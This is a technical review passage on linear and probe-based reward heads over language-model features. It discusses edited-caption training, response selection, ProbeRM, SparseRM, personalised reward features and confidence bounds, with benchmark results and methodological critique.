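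The heads in the experiments do not minimise F exactly. AdamW rescales each coordinate of the gradient, so Li, Fan and colleagues measure the trained heads instead of deriving them. The penalty also had almost no effect, because weight decay of 0.01 at a learning rate of 0.001 shrinks the weights by only about 0.2% over 200 steps. Still, every update combines difference vectors weighted by 1 − p, so the formula is a reasonable guide to where the direction comes from.

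Single-word edits keep a caption's length fixed, so comparing a caption with its edited copy can't teach the head how to score length. The head's treatment of length then depends on the remaining comparisons and on how the backbone represents length. This helps explain why the same kinds of edits produced a correlation between score and length of −0.57 with the 2B backbone and +0.44 with the 8B backbone. On the safety and bias pairs of Multimodal RewardBench, where length predicts the label, the 2B head scored 99.8% and the 8B head 18.7%. That gap makes the 8B head look worse overall, although it leads by 65.8% to 60.2% on the five categories other than safety and visual question answering.

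### Stable accuracy and different rewards

Training settings hardly affected benchmark accuracy. Li, Fan and colleagues fitted heads for the 2B model with 540 combinations of learning rate, β and weight decay. Every head correctly ranked at least 99.5% of pairs like those it was trained on, and choosing among the heads changed benchmark accuracy by 0.03 points. Other changes to training, such as doubling the number of steps, changed it by at most 1.4 points.

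This stability does not show that the heads are accurate. All 540 come from the same difference vectors with slightly different weights, so they can agree closely and share the same errors.

Changing the pairs had larger effects. A 2B head trained only on single-word edits scored 70.9% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 67.9% for the mixture of edits. It scored 63.0% on the general part, so the limits of the features alone don't explain the weak results there.

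The clearest test splits the edits by how much they lowered the score from CLIP, a separate model that rates how well a text matches an image. One 2B head trained on the quarter of pairs with the largest drops, and another on the quarter with the smallest. On the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, they scored 60.3% and 59.7%, respectively. On the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench, the first scored 78.4% and the second 72.0%. On reasoning pairs, the second led by 6.6 points.

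The hallucination gap is nearly three standard errors, but it comes from one training run per head. At 4B, the hallucination gap was 4.4 points and the benchmark gap was 1.6 points.

It is less clear how the two kinds of edit differ. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens, and the captions average 150 words, so in 43% of pairs the edit falls past that limit. The low-CLIP quarter consists of such pairs, so it may differ from the other quarter mainly in where the edit falls rather than in what kind of fact changes. Position affects this embedding because an edit can alter the hidden states of all later tokens, so an early edit can alter more of them than a late one. Corollary 1 applies either way, since it depends only on the difference vectors.

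### Edited captions against curated pairs

Li, Fan and colleagues also trained 2B models on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a curated public dataset. About a quarter of VL-RewardBench overlaps with RLAIF-V, so the last column excludes the overlapping pairs.

| Training pairs | Trained weights | Held-out pairs of the same kind (%) | Multimodal RewardBench (%) | VL-RewardBench without overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
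| Single-word edits | Head | 82.0 | 67.3 | 74.7 |
| RLAIF-V | Head | 55.1 | 57.7 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | Head and language model | 63.7 | 68.6 | 72.7 |

Unfreezing the language model raises the Multimodal RewardBench score by 11 points with the curated pairs, but there is no comparable gain with edited captions. In that setting, the fully fine-tuned 32B model scores lower on VL-RewardBench than the linear head on frozen features, although the fine-tuning run stopped early.

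One explanation is that the frozen features already separate true details from false ones, while the preferences in RLAIF-V depend on features that the network has to learn. Another is that fine-tuning on edits teaches the network to recognise edits. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say this is why reward models trained on injected errors generalise poorly. A head with 2,048 weights has less capacity to learn the patterns that identify edits.

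Estimation error could also explain part of the frozen head's poor performance on RLAIF-V. With 2,048 features and 15,000 pairs, approximating the squared error in a reward gap as 4d/n gives a typical error of 0.74. When the true gap is that size, the better response is preferred only 68% of the time. Edited pairs have much more reliable labels, so the same number of them gives a more accurate estimate of the head. The captions were also 2.4 times as long as the RLAIF-V responses.

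Zhang, Zhao and colleagues explain that the labels in RLAIF-V come from open-source models. The table therefore compares two kinds of automatic supervision, and these results do not show that edited captions can replace human judgments.

### Picking the best of sixteen captions

A reward model's practical use is often to choose among a policy's own outputs. Li, Fan and colleagues had the 2B and 8B Qwen3-VL models write 16 captions per image for COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. A program called CHAIR then counted how many of the chosen captions mention an object that is not in the image. Averaged over two sets of prompts and both caption-writing models, the rates were:

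| Caption chosen by | Captions with an absent object (%) |
|---|---|
| No choice: one caption from greedy decoding | 37.1 |
| Random choice from 16 | 39.1 |
| 8B head trained on edited captions | 39.7 |
| 2B head retrained on the policy's errors | 32.1 |
| Perfect choice from 16 | 7.7 |

The 8B head catches 76.5% of hallucinations on VL-RewardBench but is no better than chance here. It was trained to spot planted errors and still can. In a test with decoys, every scorer ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. But the resulting score difference was small compared with the variation among the 16 captions, which differ in many ways besides accuracy.

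A reward head can do harm if its training pairs contrast the wrong things. When a person wrote the preferred caption and the policy wrote the rejected one, the head learned to recognise human authorship. It scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, and the captions it chose had more hallucinations than randomly chosen ones.

The retrained head learned from 3,462 pairs in which one of the policy's own outputs passed an automatic check and another failed. About 70% of the pairs were answers to questions, and the rest were captions that CHAIR had checked. This head lowered the hallucination rate by 5.1 points compared with greedy decoding. The training pairs came from the same pools of captions as the test, so a better estimate comes from a head trained without pairs from the second set of prompts, which lowered the rate on that set by 4.1 points (95% interval 1.1 to 6.9).

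Meanwhile, accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%, and on its hallucination pairs from 76.9% to 68.8%. The head became worse at judging hallucinations in other models' responses, even though it got better at avoiding them when selecting among the policy's own. Its score on the reasoning part of MMRB2 rose from 53.3% to 53.9%, so the paper's abstract slightly overstates the decline when it says that the head scored lower on every reward benchmark. At 4B, continuing from the edit-trained head raised the VL-RewardBench score by a point. Selection can therefore improve without lowering benchmark accuracy, but a benchmark score is a poor predictor of how well a head selects responses.

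Results on 500 hard questions about images support this. When the 8B model wrote the answers, choosing among them with the 2B head gave 77.6% accuracy, and the 8B head gave 74.0%. When the 2B model wrote them, the 8B head gave 76.2% and the 2B head gave 74.2%. For the 8B model's answers, both heads beat a majority vote, which reached 66.8%, but so did ranking by log-likelihood, which reached 76.0% without training. On two standard question sets, where the most common answer is usually right, the majority vote beat the head.

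The retraining also worked for generated images. On 160 difficult prompts, choosing images with an 8B head trained on automatically checked images raised the share that met the prompt by 5.4 points over random choice, while choosing with a 2B head trained on edited captions lowered it by 6.5 points. Training the policy was less successful. One round of DPO on pairs chosen by the 8B head reduced the 2B policy's hallucination rate from 44.6% to 39.0%, but random pairs already reduced it to 41.2%.

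CHAIR provided both the training labels for captions and the final score, and it covers only objects on COCO's list. A caption can score better by leaving out detail, and it can score well even if it gets the objects' colours and positions wrong. No person compared the selected captions with the others, so it is unknown whether readers would prefer them.

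## Features tuned on preferences first and frozen afterwards

A developer can also tune the backbone on preference data, then freeze it and fit a new linear head. In *RewardUQ*, heads trained on frozen backbones did well when the backbones had been prepared this way. Tuning may lower the approximation floor, but Zhu, Jiao and Jordan proved their bound for features that do not depend on the labels, so it does not automatically apply to features tuned on preferences.

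### Five probes on a tuned backbone

In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this recipe to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They first train each model with LoRA and a scalar head on 95,017 preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Then they freeze the network and fit five linear probes, which score a response's accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context.

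The probes learn from scores instead of choices. Two language models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, rated both responses in 9,400 of the pairs from 1 to 5 on each quality, and the average of the two ratings is the target. For standardised features z, each probe predicts

s = 1 + 4 sigmoid(w · z + b),

and training minimises a regression loss. The reward is the average of the five predictions.

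In regression, every response has its own target, so features of the prompt no longer cancel. The probes therefore also learn which prompts tend to get low scores, which does not help to rank responses to the same prompt. The advantage of regression is that ten targets with nine possible values each can convey up to 32 bits, while a choice between two responses conveys at most one.

| Model | RewardBench 2 (%) | JudgeBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | xf-edu-preference (%) | Average (%) |
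|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeRM, 4B | 68.2 | 61.5 | 73.0 | 61.5 | 66.0 |
| ProbeRM, 8B | 69.5 | 65.3 | 73.0 | 64.4 | 68.1 |
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 71.5 | 60.8 | 70.0 | 56.5 | 64.7 |
| GLM5.3-flash, prompted as a judge | 68.8 | 61.6 | 79.9 | 60.1 | 67.6 |

The first three are public benchmarks. The fourth has 1,000 pairs from educational applications, which teachers judged. It accounts for more than half of the 8B model's lead over the Skywork reward model. On the three public benchmarks alone, the lead is 1.8 points.

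Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The scores below are averages over the four benchmarks.

| Version | 4B (%) | 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66.02 | 68.06 |
| One probe trained on the average of the five targets | 65.85 | 66.98 |
| Features from the top layer only | 65.18 | 67.88 |
| Five probes on features without LoRA tuning | 64.68 | 66.00 |
| Scalar head from the LoRA stage | 61.25 | 62.46 |

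Tuning the features on preferences adds only 1.3 points at 4B and 2.1 at 8B. Even without tuning, the probes beat the LoRA-tuned scalar model by about 3.5 points. Most of the improvement over ordinary reward-model training must therefore come from the teachers' scores or from reading more layers and tokens. A Bradley-Terry head on the same frozen features would distinguish between these explanations, but Wang and colleagues do not report one.

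The single probe is the closest to a linear reward head because its sigmoid ranks responses in the same order as w · z. Averaging five sigmoids can produce rankings that no linear head can, but at 4B this gains only 0.2 points.

The five scores are only partly separate. Wang and colleagues used a language model to degrade 200 responses in one quality at a time, and human reviewers corrected the edits. Each type of edit lowered its matching score more than any other score. But edits that damaged accuracy lowered the accuracy score by only 0.15, while edits that damaged clarity lowered the accuracy score by 0.63. The clarity edits also lowered the overall reward by 0.73, about seven times as much as the accuracy edits did. The clarity edits may have been more severe. Still, a policy trained on this reward could gain more from writing clearly than from correcting errors.

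ProbeRM is fast because it generates no text. The 8B version scored all four benchmarks in 33 minutes on two GPUs, while AutoRubric, which prompts the same base model with written criteria, took 11.5 hours. Ordinary scalar reward models also generate no text, and those with 7 or 8 billion parameters took 27 to 30 minutes.

### More features than training responses

The argument for frozen backbones is that a head with few weights has little capacity to fit noise. ProbeRM has a frozen backbone but a large head. For each of six layers, it concatenates the hidden state at the end of the response with the average hidden state over the answer. This gives 30,720 features for the 4B model and 49,152 for the 8B model, both more than the 18,800 responses in the training set.

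With that many features, a linear head can generally rank all 9,400 training pairs correctly whatever the labels are. For a Bradley-Terry head fitted to these pairs at 4B, with C = 1 and a largest reward gap of 2, the main term of the estimation bound would be about 17. The bound would be useless because the error in a reward gap could not exceed 4.

Yet the probes generalise, and the number of features seems to matter little. Keeping only the top layer removes five sixths of the features and lowers the score by 0.8 points at 4B and 0.2 at 8B. One likely reason is that hidden states from neighbouring layers are highly correlated, so the effective dimension is far below 30,720. Another is early stopping, since the weights start at zero and training ends when the error on 1,200 separate responses stops falling.

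A bound based on the length of the head can explain this better than one based on the number of features. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) prove such a bound in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, for logistic regression on embeddings of length at most 1. If the head has length at most W and the data comes from m raters, the complexity of the class adds 2W/√m to the bound on excess loss, regardless of the number of features. A short head on 30,720 features can therefore have a smaller complexity term than a long head on 256. However, the bound concerns average loss on new data, so it does not give the confidence width for each direction that the pessimistic estimator needs.

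### Keeping 256 directions

A developer who wants a small d can reduce the features before fitting the head. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers often find that single directions correspond to recognisable concepts.

SparseRM takes the last token's hidden state from one layer and checks which dictionary directions are active in each training response. A direction active in 40% of preferred responses and 15% of rejected ones gets a separation score of 0.25. The method keeps the 128 directions with the highest scores and the 128 with the lowest. The new features are the inner products of the hidden state with these 256 directions.

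A linear head on these products is still linear in the original hidden state, but its weight vector must be a combination of 256 directions. For Gemma-2-9B, this reduces d from 3,584 to 256. With SparseRM's 1,000 or so training pairs, a linear head on all 3,584 features could fit any labels, but one on 256 features could almost never fit random labels. SparseRM loses some of this protection against overfitting by using a nonlinear head with 512 hidden units and about 130,000 weights. It also replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with one that only requires the preferred response to score higher by a fixed margin.

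| Input to the nonlinear head | SafeRLHF (%) | Red-Teaming (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |

Dropping more than nine tenths of the features lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Much of the remaining accuracy doesn't depend on how the directions were selected, since keeping random ones lowered it by only 1.7 to 2.9 points. With the selected directions, training with the Bradley-Terry loss gave accuracy 0.4 to 2.2 points lower than training with the margin loss.

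Liu and colleagues also used each reward model to filter pairs for training a policy. The policy scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher with the selected directions than with the full hidden state. They attribute this to robustness, because the embeddings of generated and training responses have higher cosine similarity in the reduced space. But cosine similarity is hard to compare between spaces, since projecting onto directions with a large shared component can raise it without making the head more reliable. With about 1,000 test pairs per safety dataset, the differences in policy scores are also within sampling error.

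### When the estimation bound still applies

The proof of the estimation bound requires each product e_i h_i to have mean zero, where e_i is the label minus its probability and h_i is the difference vector. This holds when h_i is fixed before the label is drawn. If the same labels also tuned the features, h_i depends on e_i, and the mean may not be zero.

Suppose people choose at random, so every true reward gap is zero. A network that has memorised the labels could supply a single feature with h_i = 1 when the person chose the first response and h_i = −1 otherwise. Every product e_i h_i is then ½, and the fitted weight rises to its cap, say 2. With 10,000 comparisons, C = 1 and δ = 0.05, the radius is about 0.19, so the confidence set runs from 1.81 to 2 and excludes the true weight, 0.

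ProbeRM reuses data in a milder way. Its 9,400 probe pairs are among the 95,017 used to tune the backbone, but the probes are fit to the teachers' scores rather than the original choices. The scores and choices probably agree often, so the features may separate these responses more cleanly than new ones. This reuse would invalidate a confidence width computed from the probe data with the fixed-feature formula, but not the benchmark scores, because Wang and colleagues removed pairs that overlapped with the benchmarks. Tuning the backbone without the probe pairs would have avoided the problem but reduced the tuning data by a tenth.

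The remedy is sample splitting, in which the developer tunes the backbone on one part of the comparisons and fits the head on the rest. Given the tuned features, the remaining labels have independent noise with mean zero, so the proof applies with n as the number of comparisons in the second part. An even split makes the main term 41% larger than if all the comparisons could be used for the head. Overfitting the backbone to the first part can raise the approximation floor, but the confidence set remains valid for the best head on those features.

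The developer doesn't need to split the labels if they are used only to choose among M feature maps that were fixed in advance, such as the layers of a pretrained model. The developer applies the bound to each map with failure probability δ/M. The chance that any of the M guarantees fails is at most δ, so the guarantee holds for whichever map the developer chooses. This changes log(1/δ) in the bound to log(1/δ) + log M. Barreto and colleagues use the same argument, called a union bound, to cover a class of reward models.

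| What the labels choose | Number of maps M | log M |
|---|---|---|
| One of 36 layers | 36 | 3.6 |
| Six of 36 layers | 1.9 million | 14.5 |
| 256 of 16,384 autoencoder directions | about 10^571 | 1,315 |
| A rank-8 LoRA correction to one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with 16 bits per weight | 2^1,048,576 | 727,000 |

Choosing one of 36 layers, each with 2,560 features, raises the main term by only 0.07%. Selecting directions from an autoencoder dictionary of 16,384 has a much larger effect, adding about five times as much as the 256 weights of a linear head, although the total of 1,571 is still less than half of 3,584. Random directions avoid this addition because they do not depend on the labels. For LoRA, the union bound is useless, and sample splitting is the practical choice.

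### Features from many users and weights for one

Personalised reward models learn features from the choices of many users, freeze those features, and fit a short weight vector to a new user's choices. The new user's labels therefore don't affect the features. The fixed-feature bound applies if the new user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and some linear head on the features reproduces that user's rewards.

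Barreto and colleagues call this a reward-feature model. The reward for user h is w_h · phi(x, y), where all users share phi. Gradient descent trains the network and the weight vectors of all training users together. For a new user, only w_h changes, so the fit is again logistic regression.

The test used Gemma 1.1 2B and simulated users. Each user likes or dislikes each of 13 properties, such as response length or the share of adverbs, and always chooses the response with the better total across all 13. The network is not given these properties. It learned 32 features from 60 training users and then adapted to 500 new ones.

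| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8 |
| 5 | 58.9 |
| 10 | 70.5 |
| 30 | 76.6 |
| 90 | 79.0 |

A single reward model for everyone reached 62.6%, so personalising from five comparisons or fewer made predictions worse. Personalising from 10 comparisons gained 8 points. Ten comparisons cannot determine 32 weights, so this result depends on regularisation from the starting point and the short training.

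The features have to come from data that distinguishes users. When Barreto and colleagues fitted personal heads to 1,024 features from the single reward model, accuracy with 10 comparisons was 62.9%, about the same as without personalisation. They conclude that these features do not capture how users differ. But estimating 1,024 weights from 10 comparisons would be hard even with ideal features. The heads also received only about 384 updates per user at a learning rate of 0.00001, so their weights may have barely changed.

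For learning shared features, more users can be worth more than more comparisons per user. In the analysis by Barreto and colleagues, the variance of the measured loss is

(1/m) × (within-user variance / n + between-user variance),

for m randomly sampled users with n comparisons each. Suppose the within-user variance is 0.04 and the between-user variance is 0.01. With 100 users and 100 comparisons each, the standard deviation is 0.010. With 10,000 users and one comparison each, it is 0.002. Collecting more comparisons from the same 100 users could never bring it below 0.010.

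The simulations favour the method in one respect, because the same 13 properties determine every user's choices. In a second test, with public reward models as the users, the method matched or beat both alternatives in most cases. The simulated users also never contradict themselves, so the Bradley-Terry model does not describe their choices at any finite reward scale. The estimation bound therefore does not strictly apply.

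Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, independently developed nearly the same model, called PReF. They arrange the labels in a table with a row for each user and a column for each response pair, then start training from the table's main patterns. Random starting points gave less consistent results. On PRISM, with simulated annotators and 40 answers from each new user, using more than six features brought little benefit.

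The smaller dimension lets PReF learn more from a few answers. On a dataset of simulated users with different tastes, it scored 77% after 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. The text describes these figures as a measure of how well the model separates preferred from rejected responses, but the table's caption calls them win rates. A competing method that encodes a user's answers with a neural network scored 78%, 80% and 80%.

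PReF also chooses which questions to ask. Like APO, it looks for the difference vector with the largest confidence width, and 15 answers to questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 answers to random ones. Because each question then depends on earlier answers, the estimation bound for a fixed set of comparisons no longer applies, and Shenfeld and colleagues use a result from bandit theory that allows for this dependence. The radius of their simplified confidence set grows with e^d, which is about 400 for 6 features and 8 × 10¹³ for 32. This factor scales all widths equally, so it doesn't change which question is chosen, but it makes the widths far too large to be realistic error bars.

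In another test of PReF, 28 volunteers each made 15 comparisons to fit their weights and 15 more to test the result, using features learned from simulated users. The volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's default in 67% of the test comparisons (95% interval 57% to 77%). The personalised responses were rewritten versions of the defaults, and the test did not include a version rewritten for an average user, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from personalisation rather than from the rewriting itself.

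Further tuning of the features can reintroduce label reuse. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents PAT, an image generation method that condenses 512 visual attributes into 50 shared features. It then alternates between fitting each user's weights and updating the features on the same users' pairs. For users with 31 to 60 training pairs, this raised accuracy on separate test pairs from 75.2% to 77.1%. However, a confidence ellipsoid that treats the final features as fixed would not account for their having been tuned on the same training pairs used to compute it.

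### Probing an embedding for preference information

A developer can check whether an embedding contains preference information before relying on it. Huo and colleagues built the MRMBench benchmark for this, covering harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, they freeze a reward model and train a linear classifier on its embeddings of about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses. The easier version has two classes per quality and the harder one has three. High accuracy on about 1,000 test responses shows that a linear head can predict that quality from the embedding.

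GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a reward model, averaged 79.6% over the six qualities in the easier version, compared with 75.2% for the LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct baseline. Huo and colleagues take this as evidence that preference training adds information to the embedding. However, they also describe their baselines as trained on preference data, so the comparison may not be between tuned and untuned features.

Preference training can apparently remove information too. UltraRM-13B scored 54.5% on harmlessness, while LLaMA-2-13B-Chat scored 78.1%. But RM-Gemma-2B, an unrelated model, also scored 54.5%, and several models share a score of 90.9% on complexity. These matches suggest that some classifiers just predict the more common label.

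A low score could mean that the classifier barely trained, rather than that the embedding lacks the information. One pass in batches of 128 gives only 77 to 115 updates, at a learning rate of at most 0.00005, so with a typical optimiser no weight could move by much more than 0.006. Fitting each classifier to convergence, with regularisation chosen on separate data, and reporting the score from always guessing the most common label would make the test fairer.

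Huo and colleagues also tested whether probe accuracy predicts how useful a reward model is for training a policy. They trained ten reward models from two backbones on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs and used each one in PPO. For every quality, the correlation between probe accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. The models differed mainly in how much data they were trained on, so more data could have improved both measures. A stronger test would compare reward models trained on the same amount of data.

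Probing also doesn't test whether a linear head can predict preferences. Two probes can predict harmlessness and helpfulness well from an embedding, but if people's choices depend on how the two combine for a particular prompt, a linear head would still fail for the same reason as in the length example. Fitting the head itself on separate preference pairs tests this directly.
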